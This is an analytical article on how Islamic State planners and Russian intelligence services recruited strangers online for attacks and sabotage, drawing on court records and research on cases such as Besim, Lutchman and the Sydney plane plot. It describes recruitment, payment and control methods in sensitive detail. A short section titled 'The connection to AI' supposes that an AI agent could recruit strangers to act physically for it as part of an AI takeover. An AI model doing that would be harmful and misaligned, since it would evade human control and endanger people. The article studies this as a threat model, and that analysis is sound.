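# Remote online recruitment of disposable agents for physical attacks and sabotage

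## What it means to direct an attack through strangers online

Since about 2014, armed groups and state intelligence services have used messaging apps to get people in other countries, often people they have never met, to stab, burn, bomb or spy for them. In an early case, in March 2015, Sevdet Besim, an 18-year-old in Melbourne who supported the jihadist group Islamic State, began messaging a 14-year-old boy in Britain on Telegram. Besim thought he was taking advice from a married man and influential religious figure, according to the Supreme Court of Victoria. Channel 4 News reported in *Anzac Day terror plot* (2015) that the two exchanged more than 3,000 messages in nine days. They planned that Besim would drive into a police officer at Melbourne's Anzac Day commemorations, which honour Australia's war dead, and then behead him. Police arrested Besim a week before the event, and no attack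 took place.

Besim was considering violence before the boy became involved. He had pledged allegiance to Islamic State's leader, and in February he had started searching online for details of the commemorations, according to *Sevdet Besim sentenced for Anzac Day terror plot*, by Australia's federal prosecution service, the CDPP. The boy, in Britain, supplied a worked-out plan and claimed to be in charge. The judge who sentenced the boy, quoted in the High Court of Justice's *RXG v Ministry of Justice & Ors* (2019), found that experienced online recruiters had groomed him and "then started to use him to carry out their wishes". *Which Australian terrorist plots have been directly connected to Islamic State* (2018), by the Australian researcher Andrew Zammit, cites prosecution evidence that Neil Prakash, an Islamic State member in Syria whom Besim had known in Melbourne, first advised an attack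 and then put Besim and the boy in touch.

### The practice and its neighbours

A perpetrator in such a plot has never trained with the organisation and may never meet anyone from it. In *Islamic State's Virtually Planned Terror Plots*, Zammit defines these plots as ones in which Islamic State operatives encourage, instruct or advise the perpetrator through sustained online communication, and the perpetrator has no physical connection to the group, such as time spent fighting for it. A remote planner is a member of Islamic State who guides an attacker in another country by message. Other terms in the literature are virtual planner, virtual entrepreneur and cybercoach, which differ mostly in emphasis.

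A disposable agent, or low-level agent, is an untrained outsider whom a state intelligence or security service hires for sabotage or spying and can lose with little harm to itself. European officials say that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and its domestic security service, the FSB, hire such people. The Kremlin denies this.

Sending a trained operative takes much more work than directing a stranger online, because the organisation has to choose the person, train them and move them across borders. Islamic State used both methods. Some recruits travelled to Syria, trained there and went home to attack, while planners in the war zone guided others solely online, as Lawfare describes. Returned fighters took part in the Paris attacks of November 2015 but in none of the Australian plots that Zammit examined. A state's trained operative is usually an intelligence officer under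 diplomatic cover. Officials quoted by The Moscow Times (2026) say that Europe's expulsion of hundreds of such Russian officers pushed the GRU and FSB towards disposable agents.

At the other extreme, an organisation only publishes propaganda. Researchers commonly sort attacks by what the organisation contributed. A directed attack is one it commands, an enabled attack is one it helps with advice or supplies, and an inspired attack is one that somebody carries out in its name without any contact. Besim's friend Numan Haider carried out an inspired attack in September 2014, when he stabbed two police officers in Melbourne the day after Islamic State called on followers to attack soldiers and police. Police shot him dead. Zammit counts Besim, but not Haider, among the five Australian cases that he connects directly to the group.

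Remote planning ranges from enabling an attack to directing one. In a 2015 plot in Sydney, a recruiter in Syria known only as "Rahman" seems to have given his two contacts little encouragement or technical help, whereas the British planner Junaid Hussain gave a Melbourne teenager practical instruction. Calling both plots "directed" would overstate Rahman's role in the Sydney plot.

Hiring a known criminal face to face also differs, because the employer can go by reputation and knows where to find the man afterwards. But the boundary is less clear than the phrase "strangers online" suggests. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, keeps a dataset of people involved in attacks that it links to Russia. According to ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), about a quarter of them had criminal records, and in several cases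 Russian handlers worked through prisons, using old contacts or making new ones. Ukrainian refugees from occupied territory were often contacted by somebody they had known before the war. Sometimes the recruits made the first approach, as the group that burned a London warehouse did. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that ICCT and its research partner GLOBSEC liken this recruitment to Islamic State's earlier recruitment of former criminals. The two are alike in whom the organiser hires, but a messaging app also lets the organiser hire them from farther away.

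### The chain of roles

The organiser is the group or service that wants the act done. A handler gives a recruit tasks and pay on the organiser's behalf. An intermediary stands between the handler and the perpetrator and recruits, pays or instructs others. The perpetrator carries out the physical act. Not every plot has all four roles. For example, a remote planner who writes directly to an attacker is a handler with no intermediary. In the Melbourne case, Prakash was closest to a handler and the boy was closest to an intermediary, though the boy took over the instructing.

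A case from Lithuania shows how long the chain of people behind an attack can be. In September 2024, a network that ICCT attributes to the GRU attempted two arson attacks on a manufacturer of military equipment for Ukraine. Two Spanish citizens, one of them also Colombian, made the first attempt. A Russian and a Belarusian travelled from Spain for the second and failed to set the equipment alight. A Colombian in Spain acted as intermediary, and a Cuban went to assess the damage. ICCT's account therefore includes at least six people involved in attacking one target, and it identifies none of them as a Russian officer.

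Of the four things that pass along such a chain, instructions are the easiest to send, and money is nearly as easy. The sums are often small. According to ICCT, most of the perpetrators who crossed a border to carry out an attack received only a few hundred euros.

Supplies are harder to provide, because somebody has to carry or post them. ICCT describes a courier who moved concealed explosives between Lithuania, Germany and Poland, and Polish authorities say the GRU meant to use them in attacks. Islamic State also sent supplies at least once. Australian police said that in 2017 its operatives in Turkey mailed bomb components to two brothers in Sydney, who then tried to get a device onto an airliner. *Operation Silves*, a later study, lists the combination of remote guidance and direct logistical support among the plot's distinctive features. Most remote planners sent only messages, so their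 recruits had to use what they could find locally.

Organisers get proof back from the people they direct. The Cuban in Lithuania provided it as an inspector. Video is cheaper, and a network of Telegram channels that ICCT describes as Russian-backed offered people in Britain £100 for footage of vandalism against mosques. Islamic State also used recordings of attackers' pledges to claim attacks in public. When a truck driver killed 12 people at a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, some commentators doubted the group's claim of responsibility until it released a video of him swearing loyalty (Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, 2017, *ISIL's Virtual Planners*).

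Each intermediary in a chain also makes it harder to establish who ordered an attack, as distinct from who carried it out. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that this attribution decides which legal, financial and policy tools a government can use, so a case that identifies only the arsonist limits the response. Schuurman's study of 145 recruits, *Russia's low-level agents* (2026), found hierarchical, compartmentalised networks that seem built for deniability, but also found that Russian officers' inconsistent security undermines Moscow's claims of ignorance.

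### Control at a distance

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, whose aims differ and whose conduct it cannot fully observe. In *By Order of the Islamic State*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Olde (2018) applies this idea to attackers in Western Europe and argues that distance and loose ties let them follow their own preferences instead of the leadership's strategy. The same reasoning applies to a hired arsonist, who wants the fee and may not care about the target.

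The organiser cannot see whether the recruit has the skill for the job. The second Lithuanian team presumably looked adequate to its organiser until it failed to start a fire. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman regard remote planning as a dangerous innovation, but they concede that operatives without in-person training often lack the expertise to do what their handler asks.

The organiser also cannot see a recruit's effort or resolve. The Supreme Court of Victoria notes that Besim's trial judge relied on a single passage in one message to find a "reasonable possibility" that he would not have gone through with the attack. The appeal judges raised his sentence from 10 years to 14 because they gave more weight to the gravity of what he had planned. But the trial judge could not tell from the entire correspondence whether Besim would act, and a planner reading the same messages as they arrived could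 not have told either.

Loyalty may be the worst of these unknowns, and it is uncertain at every link in the chain. Zammit found "trust problems" throughout the Australian plots. The organiser of the Sydney plot misjudged its own recruiter, "Rahman", who was apparently trying to defect and passed on details of the plot that eventually reached Australian police. In two further cases, plotters believed they were writing to Islamic State but were writing to undercover officers. The Melbourne teenager whom Hussain instructed was also in touch with a supposed Australian jihadist who turned out to be an internet troll in America.

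The recruit is also in a weak position. He has no contract that a court would enforce, and a handler who already has what he wanted has little reason to pay. Often the recruit doesn't know who the handler is either. An unwitting recruit does not know whom the task serves or what it will really do. ICCT describes a case in which, after an arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the target house. Anyone who took that job would have thought he was serving his own cause.

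Organisers can partly remedy these problems by using people they already know. Zammit observed fewer trust problems where Australians in Syria contacted friends and relatives at home than where would-be attackers approached Islamic State members at random. Another remedy is task escalation, in which a recruit starts with small, harmless-looking paid jobs and moves on to serious crimes. ICCT reports that pay often rose along with the tasks. This probably helps both sides, because the handler learns whether the recruit will do the work and the recruit learns whether the handler will pay promptly. Reusing agents also helps, and more than a third of those in Schuurman's data took part in several operations. "Disposable" therefore refers to how little the service loses if police catch an agent, not to how many times it uses one.

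People who direct attacks remotely still have to trade secrecy against competence. Training makes a recruit more capable, but it requires travel and meetings, and it exposes experienced people to arrest. Remote contact avoids that risk but leaves the recruit an amateur. Longer coaching by message narrows the gap but leaves a longer record; the prosecutors called Besim's exchanges with the boy "unequivocal evidence" of his preparations. Splitting a job among people who know little of each other limits what any one of them can tell the police, but then nobody on the spot understands the whole plan well enough to rescue it. The people directing attacks usually respond by asking for simpler ones, such as those with a car or a knife, which need hardly any instruction.

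More contact may not make attacks more likely to succeed. Olde found that among Islamic State plots in Western Europe, closer interaction was associated with more complex plans but a lower success rate, the opposite of what existing theory had led him to expect. A single thesis is limited evidence, and ambitious plots may both need more contact and fail more often for unrelated reasons.

### Before 2014

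The method predates Islamic State. Anwar al-Awlaki, a Yemeni-American cleric with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, was famous for his online sermons but also wrote to individual followers. The best-documented of these was Rajib Karim, a computer specialist at British Airways. Karim's brother met al-Awlaki in Yemen in December 2009 and told him about Karim. Karim and al-Awlaki were soon exchanging emails, which Long War Journal (2011) quotes at length. In January 2010 al-Awlaki asked what access Karim had to airports and what he knew of their security. In February he asked whether Karim and his contacts could get "a package or a person with a package" onto a flight to the United States, and urged him to apply for a cabin crew job. Karim proposed a cyberattack on the airline and offered to sound out two acquaintances at Heathrow. Al-Awlaki offered him no money, telling him that "the compensation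 is paradise."

Investigators broke Karim's elaborate encryption and recovered the emails. A court convicted him on four counts and jailed him for 30 years, as The Independent reported in *30 years for BA terror plotter* (2011). His case already shows most of the later pattern, with an introduction through a relative, questions to assess the recruit, and a written record that helped convict Karim.

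Al-Awlaki's involvement with other attackers varied. Nidal Hasan, the US Army major who opened fire at Fort Hood in Texas in November 2009, had exchanged emails with him, which the FBI saw and took for research. Long War Journal quotes no instruction to Hasan, so his attack looks more inspired than directed. According to the US Director of National Intelligence, al-Awlaki had helped to prepare Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, an operative who tried to blow up an airliner over the United States that December.

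The Karim emails show that Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman go too far when they write that al-Awlaki could only put out a call and hope that somebody answered. They argue more persuasively that al-Qaeda got so little from the method because it preferred complicated attacks, which are easy to bungle, and lacked the social media and widespread end-to-end encryption that came later.

In *Assessing the Islamic State's Commitment to Attacking the West* (2015), Thomas Hegghammer and Petter Nesser compiled jihadist plots in Western Europe, North America and Australia from January 2011 to June 2015 and sorted them by the link between organisation and attacker. The fourth of their six types was "remote communication with directives", and Zammit believes they were the first to treat it as a distinct kind of plot. They also concluded that Islamic State was encouraging sympathisers rather than mounting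 centrally directed operations, though they warned that this could change. The Paris attacks came five months after their data ended. The category has held up better than that finding because it doesn't depend on which kind of link a group favours.

### The connection to AI

According to Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, a remote planner's main equipment is an internet connection and good encryption. An AI agent, a system that acts by itself through software tools, such as by sending messages or payments, can have both. But it cannot act physically on its own, which matters to writers who worry about AI takeover, a scenario in which AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against people's will. What such a system could do depends in part on whether it could get strangers to act physically for it. Besim took orders from a correspondent he had never met, whose claimed age and standing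 were false, and a person recruited by an AI agent might be in much the same position. But Besim reached that correspondent through a man he already knew, when his mind was largely made up, and police stopped him before he did anything.

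## How Islamic State planners directed attacks by message, 2014 to 2017

Neil Prakash, who put Besim in touch with the boy in Britain, dealt mainly with fellow Australians. Other members of Islamic State did the same work in other languages. By 2015 close to a dozen remote planners in Syria and Iraq were recruiting volunteers abroad, according to a New York Times investigation republished in Asharq Al-Awsat. At first they posted threats openly on public accounts, and some observers took them for mere cheerleaders. By late spring that year American and British intelligence agencies were tracking them, and airstrikes soon killed several.

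### The planners and the unit above them

The FBI gave the nickname "the Legion" to about a dozen English-speaking members of Islamic State in Raqqa, the group's capital in Syria. The most prominent was Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had left for Syria in 2013 while on bail. Reyaad Khan, from Cardiff, solicited attacks alongside him. Not every member was a remote planner. Raphael Hostey, from Manchester, mostly recruited foreign fighters and made propaganda. Airstrikes killed all three men in 2015 and 2016.

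Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, who called himself Abu Isa al-Amriki online, worked closely with the Legion but did not belong to it. *Shining Light on the "Going Dark" Phenomenon* (Pereira, 2021) traced direct communication between al-Sudani and three Americans involved in three separate plots. A US strike killed al-Sudani in April 2016. Rachid Kassim, a Frenchman, handled French speakers, largely through his own Telegram channel.

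It is uncertain how closely anyone supervised these men. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman place them inside the Amniyat al-Kharji, the branch of Islamic State that selected and trained people for attacks abroad. Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, one of the group's top officials, headed the branch, but Abdelilah Himich, a 27-year-old from Morocco who used the name Abu Sulayman al-Faransi, handled most of the daily work. Under Himich, regional commanders planned attacks in areas that matched their nationality and languages, and remote planners covered areas matched to them in the same way. Bahrun Naim, an Indonesian, was both a regional commander and a remote planner.

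The division by language fits this account, but it could also have come about without orders, since a Briton would naturally write to English speakers. US prosecutors described Hussain's position more loosely in the case of Ardit Ferizi, who gave Islamic State private data that put about 1,300 American military and government personnel at risk. Al-Adnani had publicly called in September 2014 for attacks on citizens of the countries fighting the group, and the Justice Department wrote that Hussain and others "heeded" that call by facilitating attacks, which they could have done without having a commander. The planners gave their recruits very similar instructions, which suggests that they shared methods but doesn't show that a superior approved each plot.

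*"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* argues that the group came to rely on remote planners because military pressure and tighter Turkish border controls had made it harder to send fighters home. This explains the practice in 2016 better than it explains how the practice began, because Hussain and Khan were already asking a Minnesota man, Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton, to carry out an attack in 2014, when foreigners could still cross from Turkey fairly easily. He refused, and a court later convicted him of lying about the contact.

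### From first message to pledge video

One of the fullest records of a planner working with a recruit comes from a case in Rochester, New York. The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2016) gives a day-by-day account that prosecutors agreed with Emanuel Lutchman, who had been to prison for robbery. Lutchman found al-Sudani's contact details in an online document by an Islamic State member and wrote to him on 25 December 2015. The FBI arrested Lutchman five days later.

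Many recruits first met a planner on open social media. Al-Sudani used his Twitter profile to tell newcomers to contact him on Telegram. In Pereira's account, the planner told a recruit to move to an encrypted app only after the recruit had shown that he was genuine. Lutchman seems to have skipped the public stage.

Because of encryption, much less is known about what planners wrote to people who carried out attacks than about what they wrote to people whom police stopped. Detailed transcripts tend to exist where an informant took part in the conversation or investigators recovered a phone, and police often stopped those plots. In May 2015, two gunmen attacked a contest for cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in Garland, Texas, and police shot them dead. One of them, Elton Simpson, had been in direct contact with Hussain. According to Pereira, Simpson also exchanged 109 messages with somebody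 overseas shortly before the attack, and the FBI could never read them. Hussain later boasted of directing the attack, but without the messages it is hard to tell whether he did so or only encouraged it.

Lutchman wanted to emigrate to Islamic State territory and saw an attack in Rochester as a way to get there. Al-Sudani told him that the Syrian border was closed for now and that, without somebody to vouch for him, he would have to prove himself. Al-Sudani offered to vouch for Lutchman and his friends after an attack and to start sending them to Libya. Lutchman told an informant that his "real intention is to do an act, to get to hijra", meaning emigration to join the group.

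A recruit could also decide by himself to attack at home instead of travelling. Junead Khan, a British delivery driver, dropped his plan to travel in early 2015 and began using his rounds to scout American bases. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman recount that in July he exchanged messages with Hussain about ways to attack. Hussain sent him a bomb-making manual, and police arrested him before he could act.

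Planners differed in how precisely they specified the target. Hussain gave Usaamah Rahim, in Massachusetts, instructions to murder a particular organiser of the Garland contest, and Rahim passed them to an accomplice. Al-Sudani gave Lutchman a date and told him to look for crowds. Lutchman chose a restaurant that he drove past with one of his supposed accomplices.

Al-Sudani also said he did not need the details, which left him little chance of noticing that all three of Lutchman's accomplices were working with the FBI. One of them paid about $40 for the knives, the machete and the other supplies. When Lutchman reported that another seemed "fishy", al-Sudani told him to be careful but to let the man carry on.

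Planners encouraged recruits throughout. Al-Sudani asked how the plan was going and promised religious rewards. Some recruits also wanted permission. Munther Omar Saleh, in New York, asked Hussain whether a friend could rightly die while attacking a policeman who was following him. Hussain gave his approval as a cleric would, although he was a former hacker.

Recording a pledge video was the last step before an attack. Al-Sudani asked Lutchman for one several times, and law enforcement agents arrested Lutchman immediately after he recorded it. When Justin Sullivan, in North Carolina, told Hussain that he would soon carry out an attack, Hussain first asked for a video. Islamic State could use the recording to claim the attack, so it may have been the most valuable part of the exchange for a planner who had supplied no weapon, money or training.

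### Abdulkader in Ohio

Munir Abdulkader, a former chemistry student in a suburb of Cincinnati, had supported Islamic State on Twitter since at least July 2014. By spring 2015 he had a passport and savings, and planned to leave for Syria on 2 May. In late April he began to doubt that he could make the journey and postponed it. The Justice Department's *West Chester Man Sentenced to 20 Years for Plot* dates his contact with Hussain to May. The FBI arrested Abdulkader on 21 May, so the two may have been in contact for less than three weeks.

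In that time Hussain supplied most of a plan for Abdulkader to abduct a military employee at home, kill him on camera and then attack a police station. Hussain gave him the victim's name and address, discussed weapons with him and praised his first visit to a shooting range. A prosecutor told the court that Hussain had helped to push Abdulkader "to a different course" once the two agreed that going to an airport was too dangerous. Prosecutors said in the Justice Department's *Sentencing Memorandum of United States* (2016) that Abdulkader acted on Islamic State's "specific instructions". This case is among the closest to a directed attack in the United States.

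Abdulkader already believed in the cause and was willing to fight. He had no known tie to Hussain before they wrote to each other. He had no gun until he bought a rifle through an FBI informant, who had been talking to him since about March, before Hussain appears in the official account.

At the sentencing, Abdulkader's lawyer said his client had Hussain in one ear and the informant in the other, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-chemistry student gets 20 years in plot to behead US vet*. Marc Sageman, a former CIA officer who studies terrorism, argued for the defence that the informant had given Abdulkader the means for an attack he could not otherwise have carried out. The prosecutor answered that Abdulkader had been praising beheadings and martyrdom for months before the informant appeared. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the FBI gave him the idea of violence, but it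 doesn't show how far Hussain would have got with him alone, because Hussain never worked on him alone. The defence asked for a five-year sentence, and the judge imposed 20 years.

### Jalloh in Virginia

The case of Mohamed Jalloh, a former member of the Virginia Army National Guard, fits Zammit's definition of a virtually planned plot poorly because he met Islamic State members in person before he had contact with a remote planner. He travelled to West Africa in 2015, met members of the group in Nigeria and waited there to go on to Libya. According to Kelowna Capital News' *Ex-Guardsman to be sentenced for Islamic State group support*, he later described guards whipping recruits with a hose to pack them into a truck. He gave up the journey and, before flying home, came into contact with al-Sudani online.

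In this case, the recruit paid money rather than receiving it. A relative of Jalloh's in Sierra Leone gave $700 in two payments to a contact of al-Sudani's there. Jalloh later sent another $500 to an undercover FBI employee he believed was an Islamic State member. His lawyers said in *Corrected Reply to Government's Position with Respect to Sentencing (2017)* that an Islamic State facilitator had asked him for money and that he gave it largely out of shame at having failed to join.

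In March 2016 al-Sudani put Jalloh in touch with a man in the United States and expected the two to carry out an attack together. The man was an FBI informant, according to the Justice Department's *Former Army National Guardsman Sentenced for Attempting to Provide Material Support*. It was the second time in four months that al-Sudani had relied on a false accomplice. He was dead by the end of April, but the FBI's operation continued. Jalloh met the informant for the second time in May. In July he bought a rifle, which the dealership disabled before he took it away.

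Prosecutors said that Jalloh thought about an attack all the time, admired earlier gunmen and asked about timing. His lawyers said that he met the informant to find a Muslim wife, that the informant held out the prospect of a marriage while pressing him to join an attack, and that he refused. Both accounts can be partly true. In the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* (2016), Jalloh agreed that he had tried to get a weapon which he believed would be used in an Islamic State attack in the United States. The judge sentenced him to 11 years, while prosecutors had asked for 20 and the defence for six and a half.

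Jalloh left prison in December 2024. On 12 March 2026 he opened fire in a military training class at Old Dominion University in Virginia, according to *Old Dominion shooter was previously convicted of Islamic State ties* (Sisak and Riddle, 2026). He killed the instructor, Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Shah, and two other people were injured before cadets killed him. An independent review called the shooting an "unpreventable terror attack", according to ASIS International's *Old Dominion University Shooting Review Produces Series of Recommendations*. Neither account mentions a remote planner. The shooting makes it harder to believe that Jalloh's interest was as shallow as his lawyers said. But it happened nearly ten years after the first episode, and it doesn't show what he would have done in 2016 if al-Sudani had introduced him to a real accomplice.

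### Kassim and the attacks in France

Kassim's contacts carried out two deadly attacks in France in mid-2016. In June, Larossi Abballa stabbed to death a police commander and the commander's partner, who also worked for the police, at their home in Magnanville, west of Paris. In July, two 19-year-olds, Adel Kermiche and Abdel Malik Petitjean, murdered a priest, Jacques Hamel, in his church in Normandy. Investigators at first saw little sign of outside direction but later linked Kassim to both attacks. They also suspected him of organising more than half of the 17 plots that French authorities foiled that year.

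Kassim had little need to radicalise these men. Abballa had a conviction for helping to send fighters to Pakistan. Kermiche had twice tried to reach Syria and was wearing an electronic tag, and Petitjean had also tried. Kassim probably died in an airstrike in Iraq in 2017. In 2022 a Paris court convicted him in his absence for his part in the priest's murder and sentenced him to life imprisonment. It is less clear how far he directed Abballa.

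Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman show Kassim's methods most clearly in their account of a failed plot. Sarah Hervouët, a 23-year-old convert in the south-east of France, was in touch with Kassim on Telegram. She wrote a will and farewell letters and filmed a pledge on his orders. He wanted her to carry out an attack in which police would kill her, but she lost her nerve. Kassim then connected her with women near Paris who were planning a different attack. Two women had already left a car loaded with gas cylinders near Notre-Dame cathedral in September 2016 but failed to set it off. Hervouët stabbed a police officer as the authorities closed in.

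Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, writing within months of the arrests, say that none of the women had any relationship with one another before Kassim brought them together. The 2019 trial in Paris complicated that account, because the two women who left the car had already been corresponding. One had posed online as a male jihadist, and the other had fallen in love with him. Kassim still moved a reluctant recruit from one plot to another within days, from another continent, which was more than Hussain or al-Sudani managed in the American cases. In general he supplied contacts, instructions and an audience. His recruits already had their convictions, and they found their own knives and car. In most of these cases there is no sign that they had known him before they went online.

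### Würzburg and Ansbach

Two attacks in Bavaria in July 2016 show how late a planner could still be involved. On 18 July a 17-year-old asylum seeker wounded five people with an axe and a knife on and near a train at Würzburg, and police shot him dead. In chats that German media later published, his contact in Islamic State proposed using a car. The boy could not drive and had no time to learn, so he took the train. He used his own weapons. He had no known earlier tie to the contact, who offered advice and encouragement. Islamic State published a video he had recorded.

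Six days later Mohammad Daleel, a 27-year-old Syrian whose asylum claim Germany had rejected, set off a bomb outside a wine bar in Ansbach, killing himself and injuring 15 people. He had failed to get into a nearby music festival. Bavaria's interior minister said that until immediately before the explosion, Daleel had been chatting online with someone who influenced the attack. Islamic State later claimed that he had fought with jihadists in Iraq and Syria. If that is true, he was closer to a returning fighter than to a stranger found online.

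### The Sydney plane plot

The 2017 plot to bomb an airliner from Sydney began through family ties. Tarek Khayat, a Lebanese member of Islamic State in Raqqa, had two brothers in Sydney, Khaled and Mahmoud. In January 2017 he asked Khaled to get in touch, and then introduced him to a man the Australian courts knew only as "the Controller". The Danish public broadcaster DR identified the Controller as Basil Hassan, a Danish engineering graduate and the suspect in the attempted murder of a Danish critic of Islam in 2013. DR's identification does not come from a court judgment, though the US government had already listed Hassan as a plotter of attacks abroad.

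Tarek and his brothers could trust each other because he knew that they supported the group and they knew who he was. The brothers were 49 and 32, older than most Australian supporters of Islamic State, and both had done manual work for years. Khaled had served in the Lebanese army.

Islamic State's parcel from Turkey arrived in April with a partly built bomb inside. The Controller coached Khaled through the rest of the assembly by message, and Khaled sent photographs to show his progress. Islamic State planners had earlier spent 17 months guiding a cell in Hyderabad, India, and had pistols and ammunition left for it in a bag hanging from a tree, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The Sydney plot was new in that they sent an almost finished device across the world by commercial courier.

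The brothers chose their estranged brother Amer, who was flying to Lebanon, to carry the bomb. They offered him extra luggage as presents for the family without telling him what was inside. He was an unwitting recruit and would have died with everyone else on board. On 15 July an airline employee at the check-in desk told him that his hand luggage was too heavy. Khaled, who had come to the airport, took the bomb out of the bag and went home, and Amer boarded without it.

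Khaled then lied to the Controller, saying that Amer had brought the bag back on his own initiative and that Khaled had learned of it only later. The judge attributed Khaled's conduct to self-preservation. The photographs had let the Controller check the bomb but not Khaled's reliability, and at the decisive moment he depended on Khaled's word. Airport security might have found the bomb anyway. Police later tried a replica at several airports, and security staff detected it every time.

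The Controller then planned a poison gas attack, but Khaled got the chemistry wrong. A foreign intelligence service tipped off Australia on 26 July, and police arrested the brothers three days later, more than six months after Tarek's first message. Khaled received 40 years in prison and Mahmoud 36, according to The New Daily's *Sydney brothers jailed over Etihad bomb plot* (2019). Amer spent more than two years in a Lebanese prison before a court acquitted him.

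### Who sought whom

Most of these recruits sought out Islamic State themselves. Lutchman wrote first, and Abdulkader contacted Hussain after months of posting in support of the group. Mohammed Ibrahim Yazdani, the engineer who led the Hyderabad cell, originally asked al-Sudani how to get to Syria. Planners who published their contact details and waited for replies had much less persuading to do, because the people who wrote to them were already mostly persuaded.

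Planners sometimes made the approach instead. Tarek Khayat approached his brothers. Hussain and Khan solicited Ali-Skelton, although he had already been debating with Islamic State members online. Jalloh's lawyers said that others initiated nearly everything he did. Some planners also contacted large numbers of people. Indian intelligence officials believed that Yusuf al-Hindi had been in touch with more than 800 Indians through Facebook and WhatsApp, Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman report. If so, the recruits in court files may be a small and unusually willing share of the people planners contacted, because those who ignored a message produced no court case.

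None of the recruits in the four main cases is known to have asked for a fee. Planners sometimes moved money or weapons to plotters, but as supplies for an attack, not as wages. The Justice Department's *New York Man Sentenced to 20 Years* records Lutchman's admission that he meant the attack to help him gain membership in Islamic State. Jalloh gave the group his own money. Recruits who acted from belief were cheap to direct, but planners could use only people who already shared that belief. A handler who pays strangers to burn a warehouse is not limited in this way.

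## How often Islamic State's remote plots succeeded, and what became of the method

Most of the plots that Islamic State directed by message failed. Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, counted 57 such plots between 2014 and 2020 and found that 89 percent failed, which leaves about six successes. In most of the successful attacks, the perpetrator used a simple weapon, such as a knife or a vehicle.

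### What the counts measure

Dass does not define failure, but notes that security services foiled most of the plots before anyone could carry them out. His total is hard to match with the known cases. Investigators or journalists have reported that attackers were in contact with Islamic State members before six attacks in Europe alone: those in Normandy, Magnanville, Würzburg and Ansbach, at the Berlin Christmas market, and in Stockholm, where a man drove a truck into pedestrians in April 2017. Garland would be a seventh case. Dass therefore either left out attacks in which the planner's role was doubtful or classed some attacks that took place as failures. A looser definition of success would lower his failure rate somewhat, but most of the plots would still have failed.

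Two earlier counts show how common remote contact was, but not how often it worked. *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (2016), by Petter Nesser, Anne Stenersen and Emilie Oftedal, examined 38 well-documented plots in Europe from January 2014 to October 2016 that had some link to Islamic State, including plots that police foiled. At least 16 (42 percent) involved online instruction from members of the group's networks. The full number was 19, and the lower figure apparently leaves out three plots by people who had also been foreign fighters. In some cases, the evidence was only strong enough to call instruction "likely" or "possible".

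*The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) covers a separate set of 38 plots and attacks, all inspired by Islamic State and in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017. In at least eight (21 percent), the plotters had "some form of digital communication" with a remote planner. This criterion is broad enough to include both Abdulkader, for whom Hussain wrote most of a plan, and people who received little more than encouragement.

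Pereira's figures for 2015 to 2019 come closest to a count of attacks carried out in the United States. Pereira classed four of 18 Islamic State-related attacks as directed, all of them in his 2015 data. He counted an attack as directed if an attacker or an accomplice had communicated directly with a planner, whatever the planner said. Two of the four were attacks on officers who had come to question or search the plotters. The third was Justin Sullivan's murder of an elderly neighbour in December 2014, months before he told Hussain that his "1st operation" was coming. Nobody has fully established why he did it. The fourth, at Garland, was the only one in which the attackers struck a target of their own choosing while in touch with a planner.

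All these figures depend on what investigators found, and they could be too low or too high. If nobody recovers the messages, an attack directed by a planner can be mistaken for an inspired one, as the Magnanville and Normandy attacks were at first, which makes the method look less successful than it was. But datasets seldom include people who ignored a planner, or who agreed and then drifted away. If they were counted, the success rate per person contacted would be far lower than Dass's 11 percent.

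### The dispute over the method

Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman called remote planning a critical innovation in January 2017, soon after its busiest period in Europe. They argued that a planner could now provide what had once required a physical network, including the idea, the target, the timing and steady encouragement. They thought this had made the "bungling wannabes" of a decade earlier more dangerous while requiring little from the group, and that jihadists were adapting faster than governments could respond.

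John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, answered in October that year that the record was close to comical. He argued that planners had almost no control over recruits, who were often gullible, indiscreet, incapable or troubled. Much of his evidence came from the same reporting and court records that others had used to warn of the threat. The two pistols supplied to the Hyderabad cell were rusty, and its 20 bullets were useless. One recruit elsewhere shot himself in the leg, and another's suicide vest was too weak to break a nearby flowerpot. At Garland the two gunmen had six guns and body armour, and a traffic officer with a pistol stopped them in about 15 seconds. In the seven American cases Mueller counted, the only people who died in planned attacks were some of the plotters. He considered the murder of the priest in Normandy about the only success the planners had.

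The counts support Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman's claim that the method spread widely, since it appears in 16 of 38 European plots within three years. Their claim about how dangerous it was has weaker support. Their best example of an agile planner is Kassim, who merged two French plots, but the merged plot ended with a car that did not explode. Most of the people jihadists killed in Europe between 2014 and 2016 died in three attacks. Cells that Islamic State had trained and sent carried out two of them, in Paris and Brussels. In the third, in Nice, a man drove a truck into a crowd, and investigators had found no sign that anybody abroad instructed him.

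A comparison of average deaths also slightly favours Mueller. Mullins (2017), in *Lone-actor vs. Remote-Controlled Jihadi Terrorism*, compared jihadist attacks in Western Europe, North America and Australia from January 2012 to March 2017. Remotely enabled attacks killed slightly fewer people on average than attacks by individuals or small groups acting on their own, and far fewer than attacks by people whom an organisation had trained and supplied. The small gap with lone attackers probably means little, because Mullins's lone attackers include the men who struck Nice and a nightclub in Orlando. Each of them killed dozens of people, and two such cases can raise an average considerably. His data also end about a week before the Stockholm attack, which killed five people.

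The Stockholm attack is also a problem for Mueller's argument, because his list omits it. According to Dass, two Islamic State members, Tojiddin Nazarov and a man known as Abu Fatima, used messaging apps to guide the driver, Rakhmat Akilov. Akilov could not build a working bomb, which fits Mueller's view of the recruits, but he still killed five people with his vehicle.

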